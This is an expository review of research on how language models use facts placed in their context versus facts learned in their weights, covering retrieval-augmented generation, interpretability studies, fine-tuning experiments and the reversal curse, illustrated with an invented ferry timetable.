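# How language models reason with retrieved facts and with learned facts

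## Two places a language model can hold a fact

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It reads the text so far, computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. When a model answers a factual question, the fact can come from its weights or its context. The weights are the numbers inside the network that training sets and that stay fixed while the model answers. The context is all the text the model can read as it answers, including its instructions, the conversation, any documents and its own earlier output. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, calls what the weights hold parametric knowledge and what the context holds contextual knowledge. In plainer terms, a *learned fact* is one the model can state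 from its weights alone, and a *retrieved fact* is one that sits in the context, whether a user typed it there or a search fetched it.

People who use language models often observe that the models tend to summarise a retrieved fact and pass it on, but reason with facts that appeared often in their training data. Whether this is true matters to writers who hope to influence models, because a place in the training data would be much less important if text found by a search at answering time had the same influence. The philosopher Craig Warmke, quoted in Daily Nous' *Influential Ideas in an AI Era*, names such influence as a motive for writing since about 2023. The essayist Gwern Branwen, in *You Should Write More Online*, holds that much of the value of recent writing lies in getting it into the models.

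### How a fact gets into the weights

Suppose a model's training text includes an invented fact, "Ferries to the island of Hallsey do not run on Sundays." Given the text up to "run on", the network assigns a probability to each possible next token. The training program then computes a loss, −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the actual next token, "Sundays". If p is 1%, the loss is about 4.6; if p is 50%, it is about 0.7. The program adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss and moves on to the next token. After enough such steps, "Sundays" becomes a likely continuation, and in that sense the weights hold the fact.

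A model's weights do not hold a fact as a separate record, the way a database holds a row. Augenstein reports that her group could remove most of the neurons in the layers where earlier work had located factual knowledge without significantly changing the model's predictions. The training loss rewards predicting text, so the network learns a consequence of a fact, such as that a Saturday visitor to Hallsey may be stuck until Monday, only so far as this helps it predict some piece of text.

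A model can also fail to recall a fact that its weights encode. Google Research's *Empty shelves or lost keys?* separates encoding (the weights represent the fact) from recall (the model produces it without outside cues) and recognition (the model picks it out from alternatives). The researchers wrote ten questions for each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and found that many factual errors by frontier models such as Gemini 3 and GPT-5 are failures of recall rather than encoding.

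Developers can add facts to a finished model by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of texts. It either changes all the model's weights or freezes them and trains a small added set, called an adapter. Fine-tuning is especially useful for research because an experimenter can invent Hallsey, add it to the model, and control exactly how many times and in how many wordings it appears in the training texts.

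### Context and the reasoning trace

Putting a fact in the context changes no weights, and the fact is gone when the conversation ends, but until then the model has very direct access to it. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that knowledge in the weights is a "hazy recollection" of the training text, whereas the context is more like working memory. Patel quantified the difference for Llama 3, an open model from Meta. Its 70 billion weights, trained on about 15 trillion tokens, provide 0.07 bits of storage per training token. The same model keeps about 320 kilobytes of intermediate results for each token in its context, some 35 million times as much. This ratio somewhat overstates the context's advantage. A token from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries at most 17 bits, so nearly all of the 320 kilobytes are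 the network's own computations about the token and its surroundings.

A model needs its weights to use any fact retrieved into its context. It can make sense of the Hallsey sentence in a prompt only because it learned what ferries and Sundays are during training.

Reasoning traces further blur the distinction between weights and context, because a model can use them to copy a learned fact from one to the other. Many current models write step-by-step text, also known as a chain of thought, before their final answer. This text joins the context, so once the model has written down a fact it recalled, it can work on that fact much as it would on a retrieved one. Google Research's *Thinking to recall* examined traces for simple factual questions and found few logical proofs. The models mostly wrote down related facts, and the researchers hypothesize that these make the right answer easier to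 recall.

Experimenters forbid a reasoning trace to see what a model can do with learned facts without one. In the talk *Out of Context Reasoning in LLMs*, the AI safety researcher Owain Evans explains that the premises are absent from the prompt, so the model has to recall them from memory. In the simplest case, it must answer immediately with a single "yes" or "no" token. The model then has to combine any facts inside its network, a process known as latent reasoning. Allowing a trace can change the result of a comparison between retrieved and learned facts.

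### Retrieval-augmented generation

The standard way to supply facts at answering time is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG): a program fetches documents relevant to a question and places them in the context before the model answers. The name and the basic formula come from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of about 100 words, and a network called an encoder turned each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects its content. From there a question passes through four steps:

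1. A second encoder turns the question into a vector of the same kind.
2. A search finds the k passages whose vectors match it best (five or ten during training).
3. The generator, a language model with 400 million weights, reads the question together with each of these passages in turn.
4. The system adds up the results to score each possible answer.

The formula for the last step is

p(y|x) ≈ Σ p(z|x) · p(y|x,z)

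where x is the question, y a possible answer and z a passage. The term p(z|x) is the probability that the retriever gives to passage z for question x; it grows exponentially with the match between the two vectors. The term p(y|x,z) is the probability that the generator writes y after reading x and z, and is itself a product of next-token probabilities. The sum runs over the k best passages, and the sign is ≈ because the calculation ignores all the others. The left side, p(y|x), is the overall probability of the answer.

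Suppose somebody asks whether the Hallsey ferry runs on Sundays. The retriever assigns a probability of 0.7 to a council notice about the timetable and 0.3 to an outdated tourist leaflet. The generator answers "no" with probability 0.95 given the notice and 0.10 given the leaflet. The total probability of "no" is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.10, or about 0.70.

Systems now commonly skip the sum. *Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation* (Sunil, V and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that joins the question and all the top documents into one context, from which the model writes one answer. This matters for reasoning because each term in the 2020 formula contains a single passage, so a generator that needs one fact from the notice and another from the leaflet never processes the two together. A shared context contains both, but the model must work out for itself that the leaflet is out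 of date.

Even in the original system, some facts came from the weights. Lewis and colleagues also built a variant that weighs the passages afresh for every token, and used it to write quiz clues about Hemingway. A passage that mentioned *The Sun Also Rises* dominated the choice of the word "Sun", but after that the influence of the passages evened out because the generator could finish the title from its weights. On Natural Questions, a benchmark of real search queries, the main system gave the right answer 11.8% of the time when no retrieved passage contained it. Overall it scored 44.5%, against 34.5% for a closed-book model (one that answers from its weights alone) with 11 billion weights. Retrieval clearly helps a model get facts right, but most of these questions ask only for a fact, so we can learn little from the scores about what a model does with a fact once it has one.

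### Ability, habit and exposure

Several people have made claims close to the common observation. Steven Byrnes, in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, imagines putting a giant textbook on a new field of science, wildly unlike anything in the training data, into a model's context without changing the weights. He says the model could "absolutely not" understand the field, criticise it and build on it. Jessy Lin, a co-founder of the start-up Engram, argues in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* that a model cannot get very far if it has to look up basic facts before each step of its thinking, and that deeper thoughts need internalised material to build on. Engram sells training of this kind, and the interviewers work for a venture capital firm. Jack Morris (2025) makes a similar argument in *Stuffing Context Is Not Memory, Updating Weights Is*, a talk whose published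 version summarises it as "A model can read your documents without learning to use them."

Karpathy's intuition, as he told Patel, is that a model asked about a book will often give a roughly correct answer, but will give a much better one if the chapter is pasted into the prompt. *When Memories Get Good*, a LessWrong post, goes further and argues that a long context plus well-kept written notes can replace weight updates for most practical purposes, though its author expects real gains in intelligence to come only with each new generation of models.

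None of these is an experiment, and they are about different things. Byrnes is talking about what a model can do with an entire field, and Karpathy about how accurately it answers questions on one chapter. The common observation is about what models usually do with single facts. It also includes a condition, "met often in training", that has no counterpart for retrieved facts, so it has to be split into separate claims before anyone can test it.

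One part is the model's ability to work out something that follows from the Hallsey fact when asked directly, whether it was given the fact in the prompt or through fine-tuning. The evidence often favours the prompt, at least when both routes supply the same data.

A model that can use a fact when asked about it may still fail to use it unprompted. Suppose a user writes, "Plan me a weekend on Hallsey, arriving on Saturday and coming home on Sunday", and never mentions ferries. A model could be able to see the clash when asked and still produce an itinerary that relies on a Sunday ferry that doesn't run. The same problem occurs with learned facts. *The Missing vs. Unused Knowledge Hypothesis for Language Model Bottlenecks* (2025) tested models on understanding patents, and had them write clarifying questions and answer these themselves. The extra knowledge this produced was about as useful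 as answers drawn from outside scientific sources. The models had most of the knowledge they needed in their weights but didn't use it until prompted.

Retrieved and learned facts can also differ in exposure, meaning how many times and in how many forms a model has encountered the fact. A retrieved fact typically appears once, in one wording. An *ingrained* fact, a learned fact that recurred throughout training in many forms, may have appeared in timetables, novels and travel forums. Comparing the two varies both place and exposure, so the comparison cannot show which made the difference. Variety seems to matter in itself. In *Towards Better LLM Creative Writing*, Gwern points out that adding paraphrases or question-and-answer pairs to fine-tuning data improves performance even though it adds no new information, and likens this to a memory that needs enough "paths" leading to it. Exposure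 may be the hard part for an author hoping to influence a model. In Astral Codex Ten's *Writing For The AIs*, Scott Alexander expects that if models simply average the opinions in their training text, one essay on religion will have very little effect.

### Telling a summary from an inference

"Summarise" and "reason with" are loose words, but each leaves traces that an experimenter can count. For the Hallsey fact they look like this:

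| What to measure | Summarising | Reasoning with |
|---|---|---|
| Content of the answer to the weekend request | An itinerary with a Sunday return, plus a note that ferries do not run on Sundays | An itinerary that brings the traveller home on Saturday night or on Monday |
| Reasoning trace | A line or two that copies the notice | Tries the Sunday return, finds the clash, goes back and changes the plan |
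| Questions several steps away | Right on "Is there a Sunday ferry?", wrong on anything further | Right on both |
| Wording | "According to the council notice, ferries do not run on Sundays" | "There is no ferry on Sunday, so you will need to leave earlier" |

Questions several steps away from the stated fact give the firmest evidence, because the model cannot copy the correct answer. For example, a vet on Hallsey must be at a mainland surgery at eight on Monday morning, and Monday's first boat leaves at nine. If asked when she must cross, the model should answer "Saturday", a word that need not appear in the notice. Two-hop questions, which require chaining two facts, work in the same way. To answer "On which day can nobody sail to the birthplace of the painter Edith Corran?", the model also needs the fact, likewise invented, that Corran was born on Hallsey.

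Scores on such questions should be corrected for how often the model can state the fact, because a model that cannot state it will fail the vet's question however well it reasons. Suppose a fine-tuned model states the Hallsey fact 60% of the time and answers the vet's question correctly 45% of the time, while the same model with the notice in its prompt scores 98% and 70%. The prompted model has the higher raw score. But if every correct answer about the vet depends on having the fact, the fine-tuned model succeeds in 45 of every 60 cases where it has the fact, or 75%, and the prompted model in 70 of 98, or 71%. Which route is better depends on whether one is measuring the whole task or only the reasoning step.

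A different problem with ingrained facts is that the model may be reciting a consequence instead of deriving it, for example if a travel forum in the training text already contained the advice to leave on Saturday. Augenstein makes the same complaint about benchmarks that have leaked into training data, where models can recall answers without reasoning and do much worse when the wording changes slightly. The cleanest experiments therefore use invented facts, whose consequences nobody has written down.

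The trace and the wording are weaker signs. In a long trace the model may just reread the notice four times, and a short trace may leave out latent reasoning, so self-checking (going back over a step and correcting it) is more informative than length. Naming the source is often only a convention, and a model can write "according to the council notice" and still send the vet home on Saturday. The phrase does hint at whether the model treats the sentence as somebody's claim or as a fact about the world, which is close to what researchers study as belief depth.

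## Why the source of a fact might change how it is used

If models treat retrieved and learned facts differently, there are at least five possible reasons. Several may affect the same answer, but each predicts different results when an experimenter changes the question, the document or the instructions.

### Five candidate explanations

The simplest candidate explanation is *copying*. Most language models are transformers, networks that keep a list of numbers (a hidden state) for every token in the context and update it over several dozen layers. In each layer, attention heads move information from one token's state to another's, and feed-forward blocks then process each state separately. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes attention heads that copy by a simple rule: if B followed A earlier in the text, expect B after the next A. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval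 Heads?* (2026) discusses related retrieval heads, which fetch the text needed to answer a query from far back in the context. Masking these few heads makes a model much less accurate about long documents, while masking other heads does not. Such heads could copy "Sundays" from the council notice straight to the output without using anything the model has learned about ferries. If copying is the explanation, models should do well when the document contains the answer word for word and lose that advantage when they have to work the answer out.

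Another possible explanation is that some of the reasoning is done in advance, during training. Training text about a real island with no Sunday ferry would probably spell out some consequences, such as the need to book an extra night, and the model may learn these along with the fact. A newly read notice doesn't include them, so the model must derive them as it answers. If so, the advantage of learned facts comes from the number and variety of training documents. A fact fine-tuned from a single sentence should then be no easier to reason with than the same sentence in a prompt, and a notice that spelled out its own consequences should remove much of the advantage.

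How often a fact appears in training does affect how readily a model abandons it when contradicted. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, had five recent models answer a question and then showed them a sentence that contradicted the answer. Llama 4 Maverick changed its answer for 84.6% of obscure facts but only 53.8% of famous ones, and the difference was in the same direction for the other four models. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, found a similar effect of frequency in 17 of 31 models, but none in Qwen3-32B, the largest they tested. They suggest that a model trained on enough text may store even rare facts robustly. Neither study offers much evidence about whether models also store a fact's consequences, since a model can keep repeating a fact when contradicted without being able to reason with it.

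The *trained deference* explanation is that models treat retrieved facts differently because of how developers tune and instruct them. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes faithfulness to the provided context as a central objective of training, and its method rewards answers that the context supports, whether or not they seem factually correct. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) pursues the same goal by training on passages that contradict what the model has memorised. Prompts can have a similar effect. Models followed a false document nearly every time when Jeripity Venkata told them to answer only from it, but between 6% and 71% of the time, depending on the model, when the prompt told them to use their own knowledge. A model might therefore summarise the Hallsey notice, rather than reason from it, because it was trained or prompted to stay within the document.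 If so, base models, which have not had instruction tuning, should do this less, and telling a model that it may go beyond the document should restore the reasoning.

But tuning can also reduce deference to the context. Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2025) found in *Context-Parametric Inversion* that models rely more on the context early in instruction tuning, then less as it continues. In the tests by Fouilhé and colleagues, post-training made Qwen3 models 12.7 percentage points less likely to prefer a memorised answer over a contradicting prompt, but made Ministral-3 Instruct models 20.9 points more likely to do so.

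A fourth explanation, *load*, is that added text changes how a model reasons, whatever the text is about. Fouilhé and colleagues put a paragraph on plant cells between a false statement, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and a question about the same capital. With 128 tokens of this filler, the rate at which the 2.8-billion-weight Pythia model followed the false statement rose from 29% to 93%. For some Qwen3 and Ministral-3 models, the rate fell, by up to 28 and 39 percentage points respectively. The direction of the effect seems to depend on the model. If load explains the common observation, an irrelevant page about medieval poetry should weaken or shorten a model's reasoning as much as a relevant page of the same length, even when the model needs only learned facts.

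Finally, the model may mark a retrieved fact as something it was told, which we call *source labelling*. Chat systems make this possible by wrapping each message in a template that shows who is speaking. *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* reports that instruction-tuned models become worse at using text supplied by the user when the prompt is wrapped in such a template, and links the decline to a bias toward different roles that the models learn during tuning. If labels matter, the Hallsey sentence should have different effects as a search result, as a user's remark and as a line in the model's own reasoning trace. Models that often name the source of a fact should also draw fewer conclusions from it.

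### Tracing where an answer comes from

Of the five, copying is the easiest to look for inside a model. Ghosh, Seetharaman and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying reliance on external information over parametric knowledge during Retrieval Augmented Generation*, looked for it in Llama-2 (7 billion weights) and Phi-2 (2.7 billion), using 1,209 factual prompts such as "Eavan Boland was born in". Their main method, causal tracing, runs the model three times:

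1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt as usual and gives "Dublin" a high probability. The researchers save its hidden states.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the tokens of "Eavan Boland", and the probability of "Dublin" falls.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back one saved state, and see how far the probability recovers.

The recovery is called the indirect effect of that state, h:

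IE(h) = P("Dublin" | noise, h restored) − P("Dublin" | noise)

As a made-up example, if noise lowers the probability from 0.80 to 0.05 and restoring one state raises it to 0.35, the indirect effect of that state is 0.30. When the prompt contains no document, the effect is large at the last token of the subject's name ("Boland"), which researchers take as a sign that the model is recalling the fact from its weights at that token.

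The team then added five 20-word segments about each subject, written by GPT-4, with the answer in exactly one of them. The average indirect effect at the last subject token fell about tenfold in Llama-2 and 35-fold in Phi-2. *From RAGs to rich parameters* (Wadhwa, Seetharaman and colleagues, 2024), a longer paper from the same project, reports a fall of about fivefold in Llama-2, from 0.2 to 0.0375, on a sample of 50 prompts. The results with and without a document are not directly comparable, because when there was a document the researchers added noise to all of it as well as to the subject.

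Their other main test, attention knockout, cuts the connection between two tokens by setting the attention score between them to minus infinity, which makes the attention weight zero. The researchers then measure how much less probable the answer becomes. With a document in the prompt, cutting the link from the subject in the question to the last token, where the model produces its answer, lowered the probability by less than 5% in both Llama-2 and Phi-2. The papers give different figures for the same cut without a document. Ghosh and colleagues report drops of 20% in Llama-2 and 25% in Phi-2. Wadhwa and colleagues report 95% and nearly 60%, and say that the 20% and 25% come from cutting a different link, between the answer word in the document and the last token. In both versions, the model depends far less on the subject's name when it has a document.

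Both papers describe this as a "shortcut" past the weights, which may be too strong. If the longer paper's figures are right, cutting the direct link to "Dublin" in the document lowered the answer's probability by only about a quarter at most, so the answer must also have reached the last token by other routes, such as neighbouring tokens or the weights. The prompt in the longer paper also instructed the models to use the context "and not prior knowledge", so a model that ignored its weights was following instructions.

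Later work suggests that a model still has the learned answer available when it copies. In *To Copy or Not to Copy*, Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026) studied three small models of one to two billion weights. They averaged each model's hidden states when a sentence about the question gave a false answer, and again when the false answer appeared in an irrelevant sentence. The difference between the two averages is a steering vector. Adding it to the model's states pushes the model towards recall, and subtracting it pushes the model towards copying. When a document stated a falsehood with authority, Gemma2-2B almost never gave the true answer. Adding 30 times the vector at an early layer raised the share of true answers to 66% on PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying popularity.

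Pushing the models towards copying was much easier than pushing them towards recall. It required multiplying the vector by only three and worked at any of the three token positions that Farahani and colleagues tried, whereas the push towards recall worked only at the false answer and made the output less fluent. This fits the copying explanation, but here too the prompt told the models to copy an exact answer from the context if there was one.

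Learned facts can also contribute when the document is correct. In *Unveiling Knowledge Utilization Mechanisms in LLM-based Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2025) found that, in base models, information from a passage first reaches the question's tokens and then the answer position, and competes with information from the weights in the deepest layers. They also identified neurons that were active mainly when the model used one source or the other. With a correct passage in the prompt, LLaMA-3-8B gave exactly the right answer 56% of the time. This fell to 43% when they switched off the neurons associated with the passage, and to 49% when they switched off those associated with the weights. Some of each fall may reflect general damage to the model, but the result is hard to explain if the model only copies from the passage.

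### How documents change a model's internal state

Yeh and Li (2026), in *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, compared the effects of relevant documents, which contain or directly support the answer; distracting documents, which are on a similar topic but don't help; and random documents, which were retrieved for other questions. They recorded the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, just before the model begins its answer, and compared it with the state for the same question without a document. They tested Gemma3-27B, Llama4-17B and Qwen3-Next-80B on four sets of questions.

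The random documents moved the final state furthest, and relevant ones usually left it close to where it was without a document. Large shifts went with refusals to answer. Instruction tuning had a lot to do with this, as the results for Gemma3-27B show on trivia questions classed as easy, meaning that the model could answer them with no document:

| Document in the prompt | Base model: correct | Base model: declined | Tuned model: correct | Tuned model: declined |
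|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 92.4% | 3.4% | 90.4% | 3.1% |
| Distracting | 79.5% | 4.7% | 8.5% | 61.8% |
| Random | 89.4% | 3.8% | 1.7% | 97.6% |

This is good evidence for trained deference. The tuned model had the answers in its weights, yet it almost always declined to give them when the prompt contained an unrelated document. Load can't explain much of this, because the base model read the same kind of document and still answered 89.4% of the questions correctly. The effect was weaker in the other tuned models, which got 34% to 39% of their easy trivia questions right with a random document. Tuning changed whether the model would answer from its weights at all, but this result doesn't show that tuning also discourages reasoning about a relevant document.

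In Llama4-17B, the states for random, relevant and distracting documents largely overlap at layer 12. The states for random documents form their own cluster by layer 23, but those for relevant and distracting documents stay mixed until about layer 35 and never fully separate. A model that represents helpful documents and merely similar ones in the same way will have trouble reasoning from the right ones. After layer 35, the states for relevant documents move back towards the no-document state, and by layer 46 the two are close.

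Yeh and Li take this return as a sign that the later layers favour the weights and limit the influence of the document. This seems to contradict Ghosh and colleagues' finding that the weights hardly mattered once there was a document, but the two teams measured different things. If a document and the weights both give the answer "Dublin", the state just before the answer should look similar whichever of them supplied it, so we can't tell from the similarity which source the model used.

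Another reason for doubt is that a document can evidently change the answer without moving the model's state far in Yeh and Li's plots, which reduce each state to two dimensions. With a relevant document, the tuned Gemma model correctly answered 65.2% of the hard trivia questions, which the models got wrong without a document, yet its states stayed near the no-document states in the plots.

### Measuring context and weights in the same unit

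*When Thoughts Become Memory* (Chlon and Huang, October 2026) compares how much a body of data helps a model when the model reads the data in its context and when it is fine-tuned on them, but does not address the mechanism. The paper calculates the loss on an outcome as in training, −log p, but with base-2 logarithms, so the loss is one bit if the model gave the outcome a probability of 50% and two bits at 25%. The gain from the data is the number of bits by which they reduce the loss on later queries.

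They prove that the average gain splits exactly into three terms, for context and weights alike:

average gain = I(Q; Z) + KL(P(Q) ‖ p₀(Q)) − E[KL(P(Q|Z) ‖ p(Q|Z))]

Q is the outcome of the later query. Z is the model's memory, either the intermediate results it computes from its context or its fine-tuned weights. P stands for the true probabilities, p for the model's predictions from its memory, and p₀ for its predictions before it had the data. KL(P ‖ p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average number of extra bits needed to encode outcomes using p when the true probabilities are P. E is an average over possible data.

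- *Information stored*, I(Q; Z), is how much the memory could tell an ideal reader about the outcome.
- *Correction of the prior*, KL(P(Q) ‖ p₀(Q)), is what the model can save by fixing its general expectations about such queries. Even data that say nothing about this particular query can help here, for example by showing what form the answers take.
- *Decoding loss*, the last term, is how far the model's prediction falls short of the best prediction that anyone could make from the same memory.

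Suppose that half of all islands have no Sunday ferry, but a model with no information about a particular island gives "no Sunday ferry" a probability of 25%. Its average log loss is then ½ × 2 + ½ × 0.415, or about 1.21 bits per island. The best forecast without that information is 50%, which has a loss of one bit, so correcting the prior reduces the loss by about 0.21 bits.

Suppose the model has each island's ferry notice in its context. The notice settles the answer, so it stores one full bit. If the model gives the right answer a probability of only 80%, its decoding loss is −log₂ 0.8, or 0.32 bits. Now suppose the model is instead fine-tuned on all the notices, and its weights retain them imperfectly, so that the best possible forecast from the weights is right 90% of the time. The weights then store 0.53 bits. If the model makes exactly that 90% forecast, its decoding loss is zero.

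The harder question is whether the vet with the early Monday appointment must leave by Saturday. Assume that this depends only on whether there is a Sunday ferry, and that the model starts with the same mistaken expectations. The notice still stores one bit about the answer, but suppose the model now gives the right answer a probability of only 60%:

| Bits per question (invented) | Ferry question, notice in context | Ferry question, fine-tuned weights | Vet's question, notice in context |
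|---|---|---|---|
| Information stored | 1.00 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| Correction of the prior | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Decoding loss | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| Gain | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.47 |

Putting the notice in the context works better for the plain ferry question. Fine-tuning works better for the vet's question, at 0.74 bits against 0.47, assuming the fine-tuned model handles it as well as it handled the ferry question. The shortfall with the notice in context comes entirely from decoding, since the notice contains everything the model needed.

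Chlon and Huang prove that if the data fit in the context window (the text that the model can read at once) and the model's memory retains them, fine-tuning on the same data can outperform reading them in context by at most the decoding loss, which is what the model loses by failing to use the data in its context. So if a model meets these conditions but reasons better after fine-tuning on a document than with the document in its context window, it must be failing to use some of what it has read.

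They measured such a failure in GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Fine-tuning the model on Shakespeare passages short enough to fit in its context window worked better than putting them in the window, by 0.35 to 0.55 bits per token, so GPT-2's decoding loss was at least that large. They attribute the gap to the model's failure to correct its prior in context, so the gap may have more to do with picking up the general character of the text than with reasoning about facts.

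In another test, a small transformer learned numerical prediction tasks from examples. When the examples fitted in its context window, reading them there beat fine-tuning on them by 2.7 to 7.0 bits per 16-example query. Fine-tuning won only with many more examples than the window could hold, starting at 128 examples for a window of 8 and 256 for a window of 16. An ingrained fact is a little like the cases where fine-tuning won, because the model has seen it in far more text than one retrieved notice contains. The limit on what fine-tuning can add assumes the same data on both sides, so it doesn't apply to the comparison between an ingrained fact and a retrieved notice.

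### Explanations that these studies cannot separate

Copying and trained deference are hard to tell apart in these experiments because the prompts often ask for copying. The wording of a prompt can also have a large effect. When Fouilhé and colleagues replaced a plain question with a sentence that began "Of course", the rate at which Qwen3-14B gave the memorised capital changed by 95 percentage points. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) found a large benefit from supplying facts that were almost certainly in the model's training data, and attributes it partly to a baseline prompt that forbade the model to use its own knowledge. An earlier clinical study, whose baseline may have allowed the model to use its own knowledge, found that supplied facts helped only when they were absent from training.

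Trained deference also overlaps with source labelling, because instruction tuning teaches a model both what the role markers mean and how to treat the text inside them. A difference between base and tuned models is therefore evidence for either explanation. An experimenter could separate the two by moving one sentence between roles while keeping the model and the instructions fixed.

Almost no research here has tested the effect of work done in advance. Most questions in the interpretability studies are about a single fact, such as a birthplace, which a model can copy or recall without drawing any consequence from it. Chlon and Huang's decoding loss would reflect a failure to draw consequences, but it would be the same whether the cause was copying, a lack of stored consequences, distraction by other text or a label on the source. To separate these causes, a study would need to supply invented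 facts in the same words through the prompt and through training, and test the model with questions that take two or more steps of reasoning.

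## Experiments that put the same facts in the prompt or in the weights

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, came close to that design. They either fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on documents containing invented facts or put the same documents in its prompt, then asked it about things that followed from the facts. The model usually did better when the documents were in the prompt. This is the strongest evidence against reading the common observation to mean that any fact is easier to reason with in the weights than in the context.

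### The same invented facts by two routes

The largest gap was in reversals. A model fine-tuned on "B's mother is A" often cannot answer "Who is A's son?", a failure that Lukas Berglund and colleagues named the *reversal curse*. The training loss helps explain this. Fine-tuning on "Edith Corran comes from Hallsey" makes "Hallsey" more likely after "Edith Corran", but no training step teaches the model to produce "Edith Corran" after "Hallsey".

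Lampinen and colleagues reused Berglund's data, which consist of one-sentence descriptions of fictional celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". For some celebrities, the name always came before the description. The test gave Gemini the description and checked which of four names it rated most likely to follow. With the whole dataset in its prompt, Gemini was right nearly every time. After fine-tuning, it was almost never right, although guessing would have scored 25%. The fine-tuned model always preferred names it had seen at the end of a sentence in training, which belonged to other celebrities. The near-zero score therefore partly reflects this preference and may understate what the model had learned.

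The other tests used nonsense words. One had 100 comparisons, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and another had 69 syllogisms ("All glon are yomp. All troff are glon."). The most realistic test started from a true hierarchy of 110 kinds of animals and objects. The researchers replaced its nouns, verbs and adjectives with nonsense, so that "dogs are mammals" became "gruds are abmes", and spread the facts over 2,200 short Wikipedia-style articles.

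| Test | Plain fine-tuning | Training documents in the prompt | Fine-tuning with added inferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity reversals | Near zero | Near ceiling | About as good as the prompt |
| Nonsense comparisons, reversed | Weakest | Somewhat better | Better still |
| Nonsense syllogisms | Above chance | Much better | Best overall |
| Hierarchy: reversals and syllogisms | Above chance | Moderately better | Often better than the prompt |
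| Hierarchy: held-out categories | Poor | Hardly any better | Still poor |

Plain fine-tuning did better at reversals in the hierarchy than on the celebrities, perhaps because related facts offered another way to the answer. For example, a model that has learned "birds include eagles" gets some help with "eagles are a type of bird" from a separate statement that eagles have wings. For each held-out category, the documents stated only which larger group it belonged to, and the model had to infer all its other properties from that group. Putting the facts in the prompt barely helped here, so a model won't necessarily draw every conclusion that follows from the facts in its context.

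The comparison put the prompt condition at a slight disadvantage. For the largest datasets, the researchers included only a random eighth of the documents in the prompt, because the model performed worse with longer prompts. They also scored answers by the probability that the model assigned to each option, so the model could not write out its reasoning in either condition.

The last column of the table shows results from a method called augmentation. They prompted a language model to rephrase and reverse each training sentence. They also showed it the full training set along with one document, and asked for every consequence it could work out from that document. Fine-tuning on the originals plus this generated text closed most of the gap and sometimes put the fine-tuned model ahead.

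The training set already implied every fact in the generated text, so the text added only reasoning done in advance. This is good evidence for that explanation of why ingrained facts might be easier to use. It also favours putting facts in the context, because the model did the reasoning there before any of it was trained into the weights.

The same account fits the finding that augmented fine-tuning worked better when the researchers split documents into single sentences. If a document states a fact and then restates it backwards, the first statement makes the second easy to predict, so the loss on the second is small and the weights hardly change. When the reversed sentence appears alone, the model predicts it less well and learns more from it.

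These results come from one paper and may not generalise far. All the models belonged to the Gemini 1.5 family, and none was a reasoning model. When the team replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense words, accuracy with the data in the prompt fell considerably, so the advantage of using the prompt may be larger for realistic facts. On some tests, including the syllogisms, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B did worse with the documents in its prompt than after plain fine-tuning. When the researchers taught Gemini an invented procedure similar to taking a derivative, putting the examples in the prompt worked better when there were few of them, but only fine-tuning kept improving as the number of examples grew.

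### Rules from the weights, resemblance from the context

Results in an older DeepMind paper seemed to favour information stored in the weights. In *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) tested whether a model applies a simple rule to a new case or relies on the case's similarity to known ones.

Suppose the council's white and red boats all stay in port on Sundays, while a private company's red boats sail. Does one of the company's white boats sail? Someone looking for a simple rule will notice that ownership alone explains which boats sail, and say yes. Someone going by resemblance won't be able to decide, because the boat has the same colour as council boats that stay in port and the same owner as the red boats that sail.

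Chan and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on cases with this structure, using pairs of number vectors in place of boats. The transformers followed the rule every time when the known cases were in the weights, but when the cases were in the context, they split their answers evenly between the two labels, as one would expect from resemblance alone.

That held only partly for language models. Had it held fully, it would have been a good argument for the common observation, because applying a rule to a new case is much of what we mean by reasoning with a fact. A language model with 70 billion weights, given shapes and colours in its prompt, followed the rule more often than pure resemblance would predict. A 7-billion-weight model did so less, and a 1-billion-weight model hardly at all. The researchers also got a small transformer to follow rules from its context by training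 it on sequences that required this. They suspect that natural language, which is full of rules, teaches large models the same thing. They did not test how the large models generalise from their weights, which would have meant retraining them on controlled data.

### Why two learned facts are hard to chain

Two-hop questions are a harder test of the weights because the model has to find one fact before it can look for the other. One example is the question of which day nobody can sail to the painter Edith Corran's birthplace. Suppose a model with 32 layers has both facts only in its weights and must answer immediately. Text passes through the layers in order, from first to last, and never returns to an earlier one.

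As the network processes the question, some layer has to turn "the birthplace of Edith Corran" into an internal representation of Hallsey. Suppose this happens at layer 12. A later layer then has to use that representation to look up the ferry timetable. This can work if the weights that hold the timetable are in layers 18 to 22. If they are in layers 5 to 9, those layers have already run by the time the representation of Hallsey is available.

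A reasoning trace removes the difficulty because the written word "Hallsey" enters the network again at layer 1, so every layer is available for the next lookup. Stating both facts in the prompt also helps because attention can retrieve them from the text.

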